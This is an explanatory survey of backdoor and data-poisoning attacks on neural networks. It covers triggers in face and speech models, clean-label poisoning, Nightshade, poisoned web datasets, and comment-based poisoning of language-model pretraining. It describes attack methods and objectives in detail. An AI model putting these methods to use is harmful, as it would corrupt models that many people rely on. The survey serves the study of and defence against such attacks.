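Liu and colleagues first tried incremental learning, which adds new abilities to a network without its old data. They continued training VGG-Face on public photographs stamped with the trigger, without any stand-ins for the old data. The attack succeeded on 99% of those photographs but on only 36% of stamped photographs of people from the original dataset. Incremental learning changes the weights only slightly to preserve what the network already does. For faces the network had already learned, the existing evidence for the right person outweighed the new link to the trigger.

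They also tried giving the attacker a small part of the original data. They retrained the network on increasingly large portions of that data, with and without the trigger, and tried to extrapolate the parameters that the full dataset would produce. Extrapolating with an exponential curve gave a network that was 64% accurate on clean faces, and the trigger worked 68% of the time.

Another design let the attacker pick any logo as the trigger, find the neurons that responded to it and increase their weights. The altered network was 65% accurate on clean inputs, and the trigger worked 64% of the time. An arbitrary logo tends to affect many neurons slightly, so the attacker has to increase many weights, which disrupts ordinary recognition. BadNets can use an arbitrary sticker because its attacker has the original data and can train the network to detect almost any mark.

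Finally, they computed a trigger that directly activated the output neuron for the chosen person. It worked on 18.7% of faces from the original dataset, compared with 100% for a trigger of the same size and transparency aimed at an inner neuron. No layers come after the output, so there was nothing left to retrain, which makes this design close to an ordinary adversarial example.

### Results on faces, speech, age and sentences

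Liu and colleagues tested each backdoored network on the dataset that came with it, which they did not use in the attack, and on similar data from elsewhere. The speech network recognised spoken words, and its trigger was a short noise. The sentence network classified text as positive or negative, and its trigger was a sequence of five neutral words that made it classify text as positive.

| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy lost (points) | Success on original data with trigger | Success on outside data with trigger | Computing time |
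|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0% | 2.6 | 95.5% | 100% | 87 hours |
| Speech recognition | 99.0% | 3.0 | 100% | 100% | 7 hours |
| Age recognition | 55.8% | 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 7 hours |
| Sentence attitude | 79.0% | 3.5 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 1.7 hours |

The paper's definitions and more detailed results show that 75.4% is the face network's accuracy after the attack, although the paper also describes it as the original accuracy and the slides from the accompanying talk give the same impression. The original figures in the table are therefore the accuracy after the attack plus the accuracy lost.

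For faces, the success rate on outside data is a poor test. The outside photographs show people the network never learned to recognise, so the trigger has little to override. Even the trigger that failed to raise its neuron above 0 succeeded on 99.7% of them. The success rate on the original people is more informative, and it depended heavily on the trigger's appearance.

The 95.5% comes from a logo-shaped stamp, the best of three shapes. A square succeeded on 86.8% of the original faces, and a watermark spread across the picture on 59.1%. The square worked less often when it was more transparent, succeeding on 98.8% of original faces when opaque, 59.2% at 50% transparency and 36.2% at 70%. The paper lists the logo as 70% transparent, but it was probably closer to 30%, because the square tested alongside it matches the 30% transparent square in clean accuracy and in trigger success on the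 original faces.

The small loss in age recognition also understates the damage. The network sorts faces into eight age bands, and in a technical report with the same title, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017) also counted answers in a neighbouring band as correct. By that measure, the backdoored network's accuracy fell by 8.5 points, so its mistakes were larger, though hardly more frequent.

The sentence results lack a baseline. The network has only two answers, and every sentence it would have classified as positive without the trigger also counts as a success. On the original data, a one-word trigger had a success rate of 75.3% and a three-word trigger 76.6%, which may not be far above the rate without a trigger.

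All the computing times are for a laptop, which Liu and colleagues say in their slides had no graphics processor. Reconstructing the training inputs took most of the time. For faces it took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, because the network needed a stand-in for each person. Computing the trigger took 13 minutes, and retraining took less than four hours. The paper's claim that the attack can backdoor a very complex network within a day is therefore wrong for its largest example, though a few days on a laptop is still short compared with the weeks or months it usually takes to train such networks originally.

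### A simulated car and a roadside billboard

In the fifth experiment, Liu and colleagues attacked a network that steers a car in the Udacity driving simulator. The BadNets road-sign experiment, by contrast, used stop signs and a sign classifier. The steering network receives a view of the road and outputs a steering value between −1 and 1. The trigger was a special image on a roadside billboard. The researchers placed the billboard at several points in the simulated world and retrained the network to turn slightly to the right when the billboard was in view.

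The steering error was a sum of squared differences from the correct steering values. Without the billboard, it was 0.018 both before and after the attack. With the billboard in sight, it was 0.393, and the car eventually ran off the track.

The paper's introduction also describes a hypothetical sign that makes a self-driving car turn round. The example of a stop sign read as a speed limit comes from Gu and colleagues, who tested how a network labelled photographs and did not steer a vehicle. The billboard experiment included steering, so one wrong decision could affect the next, but it took place entirely in a simulator.

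### At the edge of data poisoning

| | BadNets (Gu and colleagues) | Trojaning Attack (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Training data and control of the training process | The finished network's design and parameters, but not its original data |
| Who chooses the trigger | The attacker, freely | The attacker chooses the shape and position; the pixel values come from the network |
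| What the attacker changes | The training set, and through it the network's parameters | The later layers of an existing network |
| How the result spreads | The trainer returns the network to a customer or publishes it | The attacker republishes a modified copy of a public network |

In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify BadNets as backdoor poisoning but the Trojaning Attack as model poisoning. The boundary is not sharp, because Liu and colleagues' attacker does train on deliberately mislabelled examples, which fits the definition of data poisoning. But the attacker creates those examples after the original training has finished, and the victim receives the model without ever seeing the poisoned data.

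Like the Trojaning Attack, BadNets can reach its victim as a finished model, but Wenger and colleagues showed that someone who only contributes to a dataset can also use its basic method. That person can't use the Trojaning Attack in the same form, because its trigger depends on the parameters of one particular network, and the attacker has to retrain that network and persuade people to use the altered copy.

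To make a copy more attractive, Liu and colleagues also retrained some backdoored networks on the public dataset they later used to measure accuracy. The age network then scored 63.7%, compared with 55.8% for the original, though the trigger's success rate on the original data fell to 84.9%. They concede that the higher score does not mean the network is better on new inputs, but argue that people who compare models on that dataset alone might still choose it. They did not upload their high-scoring copies of two popular image classifiers to the website that hosted the originals, citing security and ethical reasons. They do offer other backdoored networks, labelled as such, in a public code repository.

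Filtering the victim's dataset cannot remove the poison, because the poison never enters it. Liu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor would survive in a network adapted to a new task. They adapted their backdoored age network to recognise gender, retraining only its last two layers. The adapted network was 76.2% accurate on ordinary faces, almost as accurate as one adapted from the original network. On faces with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 56.0%, while the other network still reached 74.8%.

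## Poisoned images that pass inspection

A person can find the poisoned images in the BadNets training data by eye. A stop sign with a yellow square on it is labeled "speed limit", and in the digit experiment mislabeled images made up at least a tenth of the training set. Researchers have since designed attacks that need far fewer images, hide the trigger and, eventually, need no false labels.

### Fewer images and fainter triggers

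Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. Their attacker adds a few labelled photographs to the training set without knowing the network's design or seeing the rest of the data. This attacker is in a much weaker position than the outsourced trainer in BadNets, but is not quite an outsider, because the attacker sets the labels. Chen and colleagues have in mind an insider or an intruder in the team that collects the data.

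The training set had about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. In the simplest attack, the attacker takes one photograph of a face, makes five copies with slight random noise and labels them as someone else. In all ten trials, the trained network identified the photograph, and new noisy copies of it, as the person the attacker had chosen.

A trigger that works on any face takes more examples. Chen and colleagues pasted a pair of purple sunglasses onto 57 faces and gave them all the same false name. The trained network then assigned that name to about 90% of other faces with the same glasses, while its accuracy on unaltered images stayed within half a percentage point of the original 97.8%.

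The 57 images are less than 0.01% of the dataset, but they are all labeled with the same name. People in the dataset have about 470 images each on average, so the poison would be about 11% of the images under a typical target's name. The researchers also trained on an equal number of images per person in each pass, so the size of the rest of the dataset mattered little. As with the rare surname in the spam filter, the attacker competes only with the clean examples that affect the same prediction.

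To hide the trigger, Chen and colleagues blended a pattern faintly into the whole picture, which is the same as using a small mask value at every pixel in the stamping formula. At 20% strength, a cartoon was still easy to see, but random noise was hard to notice.

The attacker can use a stronger version of the trigger later. After training on 115 faces with the faint noise, the network gave the attacker's answer on 54% of faces with noise at the same strength and 97% of faces with noise at 50%. The purple sunglasses also worked when they were faint in 57 training images and solid in the test. Large black-framed glasses worked only 7% of the time with 57 poisoned images, possibly because thin frames change fewer pixels. With 577 images, every pair worked more than 90% of the time.

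Five volunteers also wore real glasses in front of a camera. For this test, the poison had to include photographs of other people wearing the glasses as well as edited images. With 40 poisoned images, the attack succeeded in every photograph of two volunteers wearing real sunglasses. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images.

All these attacks still use false labels. Each poisoned image shows one person under another's name, which a checker who knows the faces would notice. The method also requires the attacker to be able to set labels.

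### Feature collision

Clean-label poisoning removes this last visible sign. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack meant to make a network misclassify one particular image, the target, without adding a trigger to it or altering it in any other way. Suppose the target is a photograph of a fish and the attacker wants the network to classify it as a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base, and changes its pixels slightly, so that it still looks like a dog to a person but the network represents it internally much as it represents the fish. A human labeller then correctly labels it "dog".

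The poisoned image is the solution of

$$x_{\text{poison}} = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert f(x) - f(x_{\text{target}}) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the image's features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The first term is small when the image has nearly the same features as the fish, a match called a "collision". The second is small when the image's pixels are close to those of the dog photograph. A higher $\beta$, which the attacker chooses, makes the image look more natural but worsens the match in features. The attacker finds the image by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to reduce the first term and then moving them part of the way back towards the dog photograph.

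Both terms can be small at once because many tiny changes to pixels can add up. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and its value is 0 for the dog and 10 for the fish. The first term starts at 100. If every pixel in the dog image changes by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, the feature rises by 10 and the first term falls to 0. The second term rises only to $\beta \times 10{,}000 \times 0.01^2$, which is 0.1 if $\beta$ is 0.1.

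The final layer draws a boundary between classes in feature space. An unpoisoned network would place the altered dog image among the fish. Training on that image with the label "dog" moves the boundary until the image is on the dogs' side, and the real fish image, which has almost the same features, usually ends up there too.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested transfer learning. They kept all but the last layer of a public network fixed and trained that layer on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish, plus one poisoned image. They repeated this for 1,099 targets, and the attack succeeded every time. Accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attack also succeeded every time when no pixel could change by more than 2 levels out of 255. But the conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the fixed layers exactly. The last layer also had 2,048 adjustable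 weights for 1,801 images, enough to fit every image, including the poisoned one.

A single poisoned image failed when further training could change all the network's layers. The researchers tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with a network they had already trained on clean data. The further training changed the early layers rather than moving the boundary, so the poisoned frog had the features of a frog again and the target, an airplane, remained among the airplanes.

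To keep the two together, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each poisoned image and used many different base images. With 50 such images, they made the network mistake a chosen bird for a dog about 60% of the time. They report that people often find the faint copy hard to recognise at 30% strength but notice it at 50%. Attacks succeeded 70% of the time on airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with low confidence, compared with 53% on airplanes chosen at random.

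Zhu (2019) pointed out in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that researchers had shown clean-label attacks only when they had complete knowledge of the victim's model. Zhu's method, Convex Polytope, surrounds the target with several poisoned images in feature space, so the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. A straight boundary that puts all the poisoned images on one side must therefore put the target there too. Each poisoned image no longer needs to match the target closely, which helps when the victim's network computes somewhat different features.

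### Gradient matching

A victim who trains a network from scratch starts with random parameters, so the attacker does not know what features the network will compute. In *MetaPoison* (2020), Huang and colleagues reported the first clean-label attack to succeed in this setting. The attack simulates steps of the victim's training to calculate how a change in the poison would affect the target. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues estimated that poisoning ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, in this way would take over 500 days on one graphics processor, whereas their own method took less than four hours.

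They began with an attack that a clean-label attacker cannot carry out. To have a network classify a photograph of an otter as a dog, it would be enough to add the otter to the training set with the label "dog". In each update, training computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the effect of each parameter on the loss, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The mislabelled otter would contribute the gradient

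$$g_{\text{target}} = \nabla_{\Theta}\, \mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta}(x_{\text{target}}),\, z_{\text{attacker}}\big)$$

where $z_{\text{attacker}}$ is the label "dog". The attacker alters real photographs of dogs so that their combined gradient $g_{\text{poison}}$, computed with their correct labels, points in the same direction. An update of step size $\eta$ on these photographs changes the loss on the mislabelled otter by approximately

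$$-\eta\; g_{\text{target}} \cdot g_{\text{poison}}$$

so whenever the product of the two gradients is positive, training on the dogs also makes the network more likely to call the otter a dog. The attacker adjusts the pixels of the dog photographs, within a fixed limit, to minimise

$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{target}} \cdot g_{\text{poison}}}{\lVert g_{\text{target}} \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{poison}} \rVert}$$

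This value is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. With two parameters and $g_{\text{target}} = (3, 4)$, a poison gradient of $(4, 3)$ gives 0.04, so the attack should work well. A poison gradient of $(4, -3)$ gives 1, so training on the poison does not help the attacker.

The attacker computes the gradients for only one trained network, but gradients change throughout training, so the method relies on the match carrying over to networks with other parameters. Geiping and colleagues found that it carried over well enough. In an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 network, training generally worked against the attacker's label, but in a poisoned one the average alignment stayed positive throughout.

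Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, or 500. In 90% of the networks they then trained from scratch, the target image received the attacker's label. The rate was 42.5% for MetaPoison and 1.25% for feature collision, two other poisoning methods. On ImageNet, they altered 0.05% of the images, or about 640, changing no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255, and the attack succeeded 80% of the time. They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to a Google service that trains models without revealing their design. The attacker's label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs, but came first in only one. That test used a single target and allowed larger changes to the pixels.

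### How much depended on the test conditions

The main objection to these results came partly from the same researchers. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark to compare such attacks under equal conditions. Tom Goldstein, who co-wrote *Poison Frogs* and *Witches' Brew*, also worked on the benchmark.

They reconstructed the original tests of four attacks, then changed one condition at a time, with 100 trials for each. The attacks were feature collision, Convex Polytope and two clean-label attacks that use a trigger. The clean-label backdoor alters correctly labelled images to make them harder to classify, then adds a small patch, so the network tends to rely on the patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor gives its poisoned images the features of a picture with a patch, so the patch never appears in the training set.

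Small changes to the test conditions made the attacks much less successful. When models were trained with a more common algorithm and with random cropping and flipping of the images, which is standard practice, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51% and that of Convex Polytope from 88% to 19%. Feature collision, Convex Polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor each succeeded less than 20% of the time against a network design the attacker had not used to make the poison. Some of the supposedly clean images were also visibly altered, including one of a cat that was no longer recognisable as a cat.

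Schwarzschild and colleagues then limited every attack to changes of at most 8 levels per pixel. In the transfer tests, the victim trained only the last layer, on data that had not been used to train the earlier layers. Bullseye Polytope is a later variant of Convex Polytope.

| Attack | Original conditions, reconstructed | Transfer, network known to attacker | Transfer, network unknown | CIFAR-10 from scratch, 500 poisoned images |
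|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% |

Some of the lowest figures may reflect little more than ordinary mistakes. A network that is right 95% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would give any particular wrong answer about 0.6% of the time.

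Gradient matching partly overcomes the objection. Geiping and colleagues had also found that random crops and flips could ruin an attack. In one CIFAR-10 test, success dropped from 100% to 32.5% when only the victim used them, but recovered to 91% when the attacker applied similar changes while making the poison. When the team ran gradient matching on the benchmark, it succeeded about 30% of the time on average, but only 8% on one unfamiliar network design. Making the poison with a mixture of designs raised success on that design to 35% and the average to 41%. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many published methods pose no practical threat but some recent ones are a cause for concern.

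A more basic limit is that attacks without a trigger aim at one exact image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target from left to right, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time. An attacker who wants a security camera to overlook a particular car cannot choose the exact picture it will take. The benchmark scores do not show whether gradient matching has the same weakness, because they come from tests on unaltered targets. A trigger avoids the problem in principle, since it is meant to work on any image that contains it, but the attacker has to get the trigger in front of the camera.

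### Nightshade

Text-to-image models learn from captioned pictures and generate new ones from written prompts. Their training sets contain hundreds of millions of images, so poisoning even 1% would take millions. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) argues that the number of training images related to the targeted subject matters more than the total. In LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images, "dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions, and more than 92% of the nouns counted appear in fewer than 0.04%. An attacker who wants to change just what the model draws for "dog" has to outweigh only the clean images of dogs and related subjects.

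They first tried pictures of cats with captions about dogs. After 1,000 such pairs, the models they tested drew the wrong thing more than 90% of the time. But anyone who compares the caption with the picture can see the mismatch, and so can the software that developers use to filter their data. Nightshade keeps the captions true:

1. Collect real photographs of dogs whose captions are mainly about the dog.
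2. Have a public text-to-image model generate typical pictures of cats.
3. Change each dog photograph slightly until the model's feature extractor gives it nearly the same features as one of the cats, with a penalty if the change becomes too visible.

This is feature collision with a caption in place of a class label. The model learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat. Shan and colleagues say the attack needs few images because the poisoned images are consistent. Ordinary photographs of dogs vary in breed and background, and their captions vary in wording, so the updates they cause partly cancel out, whereas the poisoned images all move the model towards the same typical cat.

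Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four models, including Stable Diffusion XL, and had an image classifier judge whether each generated picture showed the concept in the prompt. Unpoisoned models failed less than 8% of the time. With 50 poisoned images, the failure rate was between 70% and 80%, and with 200 it was above 84%. They also claim that fewer than 100 images can completely control a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a somewhat stronger claim than these rates support. Some of the pictures that passed were also unusable, such as a dog with six legs.

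Poisoning "fantasy art" also changed the pictures for "dragon" and for Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist. After separate attacks on 250 concepts, Stable Diffusion XL could no longer produce meaningful pictures. Li and colleagues describe a similar attack on models that turn images into text, in which the poisoned model describes one concept as if it were another.

The figure of fewer than 100 images depends on how the developer trains the model. Shan and colleagues took the finished Stable Diffusion XL and updated it on 100,000 more images. If "dog" is as common there as in LAION-Aesthetic, only about 100 of those images have captions that mention a dog, so 100 poisoned images would make up half of the new material on dogs. The result is still striking, because the three finished models they updated had already seen an average of nearly a million images related to each concept. But a model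 trained from scratch on the full collection is much harder to poison. Against a smaller model trained from scratch, the attack needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the number of clean images related to the concept. If that ratio held for the roughly 600,000 images captioned "dog" in LAION-Aesthetic, the attack would need about 12,000 poisoned images.

### Artists and their critics

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a tool for artists and other image owners. Owners can join opt-out lists or ask crawlers to stay away, but developers can ignore these requests, and owners can't check whether they complied. If scraped pictures might damage the model, the developer has a reason to leave them alone. An earlier tool, Glaze, has the narrower purpose of stopping people from copying one artist's style by fine-tuning a model on 10 or 20 of that artist's pictures. Nightshade is meant to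 damage the base model for everyone who uses it.

Many people wanted such a tool. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, report 250,000 downloads of Nightshade within five days of its release. They also studied Reddit communities devoted to the conflict over AI and found that more than half of the actions against AI discussed there were aimed at crawling or pretraining data, mostly through altered images. (Poison Fountain and crawler tarpits, which feed misleading or endless text to crawlers, are attempts to do the same with words.)

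The technical objection is that a developer can weaken the protection. Zhang and colleagues cite follow-up research in which protections of this kind became less effective when developers adapted their training or upscaled the images first. This is plausible because the poison consists of small, precise changes to pixels, and upscaling recalculates every pixel. Once a protected picture is online, a developer can also keep a copy and wait for a method that removes the protection, while the artist cannot update copies that others have already saved.

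Shan and colleagues, however, report that Nightshade resisted several existing defences and worked on models other than the one used to make the poison. Zhang and colleagues discuss Glaze and Nightshade together and give no figures for the loss of protection, so it is unclear how much of Nightshade's effect survives. Even a partial effect might deter some developers, since processing hundreds of millions of images costs money and developers cannot easily tell which images need it.

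Another objection to poisoning itself is that a damaged base model affects people who had no part in collecting the pictures, including artists who use it in their own work. The attacker also does not need to own the images. Shan and colleagues describe the attack as feasible for typical internet users, so somebody could use it just as easily to make a model draw a competitor's product badly.

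## How poisoned text gets into web-scale datasets

To get poisoned text into a training set through the open web, an attacker has to place it on a page that a crawler visits, and the text then has to survive every step of the curation pipeline. This pipeline extracts text from the crawled pages, filters it and removes duplicates. Developers of language models collect billions of web pages and discard most of them.

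### From web page to training text

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007, though some companies run their own crawlers. A crawler requests a page and stores what the server returns, and nothing at this stage checks the content. Site owners can block crawlers, and Zhang and colleagues note that over a million customers of Cloudflare, a web-security company, had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025.

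A raw page mixes the article with menus, buttons and legal notices, so the next step extracts the main text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built FineWeb, an English dataset of 15 trillion tokens, from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, they report that models did better when trained on text from a dedicated extraction program than on Common Crawl's own plain-text files. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports the same for two such programs, each of which raised its benchmark score by at least 2.5 points. These programs look for a page's main content, but they do not reliably separate the site owner's words from visitors' comments.

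Next, FineWeb's pipeline filters pages by checking their addresses against a blocklist of adult sites, then keeping those that a language classifier scores at 0.65 or higher for English. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), about 40% of documents reach that score. Further rules use surface features such as length, repetition and punctuation to remove gibberish, lists of keywords and leftover menus. None of these rules checks whether a statement is true, so a false sentence in ordinary English passes as easily as a true one.

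How much text a filter removes depends heavily on what ran before it. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) ran its language filter early. Only 48% of documents were left after it, and it accounted for most of the loss. *Olmo 3* (2025) ran its language filter after other rules had removed 76% of the pages, and it removed only another 2.5% of the original pool.

Many pipelines add a learned classifier that scores each page for quality. The score measures how closely the page resembles examples of good text chosen by the developers, so a well-written falsehood can score highly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of 245 billion raw pages that was filtered with rules and then with classifiers for general English, science and code pages, but not for mathematical ones.

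Deduplication removes repeated text. Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, a method that breaks each document into all its runs of five consecutive words. The similarity $s$ of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together. To avoid comparing every pair directly, MinHash computes 112 short codes for each document, and any one code matches between two documents with probability $s$. The codes form 14 groups of 8, and the method treats two documents as duplicates if all the codes in at least one group match. The probability of this is

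$$1 - (1 - s^{8})^{14}$$

which is 77% for documents that are 75% similar and over 99.9% for documents that are 90% similar. This catches pages copied in bulk, but it compares whole pages. If the same 37-word comment appears on two otherwise different pages of 500 words, the pages are only about 3% similar, and the method has practically no chance of pairing them.

Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 snapshots against one another. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, and in the snapshot they examined, the remaining text was worse than what they had removed. They therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately, which gave better models. As a side effect, a page that stays online for years, poisoned or not, can enter the dataset once per snapshot.

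### Links whose contents can change

Most poisoning experiments assume that the attacker can alter the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could do this without guessing which pages a developer will collect.

Split-view poisoning works on datasets that consist of links. A large collection of captioned images can take up hundreds of terabytes, and other people own the images, so maintainers often publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each. Users download the images from those addresses, perhaps years later, when some of the domain names have expired. Whoever buys an expired domain controls what people download from its addresses, while the captions in the list stay the same.

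LAION-400M and COYO-700M are lists of about 400 million and 750 million images. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could control 0.01% of either dataset, roughly 41,000 or 75,000 images, for about $60 a year at 2023 prices. New datasets are vulnerable too, because domains can expire while the maintainers are still collecting images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total already hosted 0.1% of its images.

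An attack on an old list of image links matters only if people still download from it. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning error messages instead of images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested whether an attacker who cannot change the captions could still affect a model. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images for each target, about 0.00025% of the dataset. They chose images that had captions suited to the attack and were hosted on domains that were for sale. They then trained a model that matches images with text. The attack gave a chosen image the wrong label in 60% of cases, and in about 90% it made a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe. These rates are rough because each goal was tested on only ten target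 images.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the method. They looked for domains whose owner and images had both changed since a dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions 3M, an older list of 3.3 million images, the only suspicious domain belonged to a reseller who returned an advertisement for every request. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a sample of the domains because so many images had changed for ordinary reasons.

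The remedy is to check each downloaded image against a cryptographic hash of the original. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish hashes of their images. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Anyone who uses the check is safe from this attack but loses a lot of data, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the original file.

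COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, which still match after small changes to an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only on datasets without standard integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacks these checks, including three released after they first published their warning.

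### Snapshots taken at predictable times

Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl its live site and instead publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps any that is present when an article is copied. Because the copying follows a public schedule and a fixed order, an attacker can estimate when a particular article will be copied and edit it shortly before. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

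"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles into a snapshot by making them just before each article is copied. The estimate is based on past snapshots and 18 months of edit records, and the researchers made no edits themselves. They could predict the time of copying to within about 30 minutes in most cases, and about 32% of the reversions they identified had taken more than an hour. Bans and limits on how fast one account can edit would probably keep the real figure well below 6.5%. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with a highest estimate of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict.

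Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back while volunteers correct it. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers catch in time from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. Neither remedy would work for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare a page with and no moderators to undo bad edits.

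### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training dataset for Olmo 3, whereas Common Crawl supplies about 97%. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether an outsider could poison training data by using automated accounts to post comments on ordinary websites.

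They split the probability that a poisoned comment reaches the training set into three parts:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page accepts text}) \times P(\text{text extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

The second and third parts apply only to pages that passed the previous part. For the first, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments in the stored copies with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran an extraction program, which kept the inserted text 71.9% of the time.

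For the third, they used the filters from Dolma 3. General rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, which makes 5.5% overall. Deduplication made no difference. The whole calculation is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, without explaining the difference.)

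The filters remove most poisoned pages for reasons that have little to do with the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned ones. The filters accept or reject a page as a whole, so a comment on a good article usually enters the dataset with it.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share. Poisoning that much would require the attacker to comment on every page that has comments, so 0.13% is an upper limit. They also consider a smaller goal of 250 poisoned documents, which Souly and colleagues (2025) found was enough to plant a backdoor in a pretrained model. At a rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, around 6,500 of which would have comments.

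The first part of the calculation is probably an overestimate, because a page can display comments without letting strangers post. In the paper's appendix, which uses a different and much larger sample, only 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. If that held for the main sample, the rate for attackers without accounts would fall to about 0.03%, and they would have to try more than 800,000 pages. Spam filters and moderators would lower the rate further. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues posted only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common platform in their data, and not on real websites. They confirmed that anonymous comments went through under the default settings and survived extraction. They tested only one curation pipeline, and AI companies may crawl and filter differently.

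Advertisements did not work as a way to insert poisoned text. Advertising networks also place outsiders' content on millions of pages, but a page usually loads its advertisements by running JavaScript, which Common Crawl does not do. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. When Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but in separate frames whose text the extraction program could not read. The little text that appeared in the page itself came from the advertising networks' software, not from advertisers.

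### The effect on models before and after fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues tested what such comments might do by training language models of five sizes on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival. The three pairs of rivals were two carmakers, two aircraft manufacturers and two vaccine makers. For each pair, they wrote 60 passages, repeated 40 of them many times in the training data, and kept 20 for testing. The test compared the probability the model assigned to a passage praising the attacker's company with the probability it assigned to the same passage with the names swapped.

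They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour, as a developer would to make an assistant. The table gives the change in how often a model preferred the attacker's company, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size. The poisoning rates are shares of the pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
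|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the highest poisoning rate had about the same effect on models of every size, but the lowest rate affected larger models more. Graf and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text, so at the same rate the largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned passages as the smallest. The larger effect at the lowest rate may be due to the number of poisoned passages as much as to model size.

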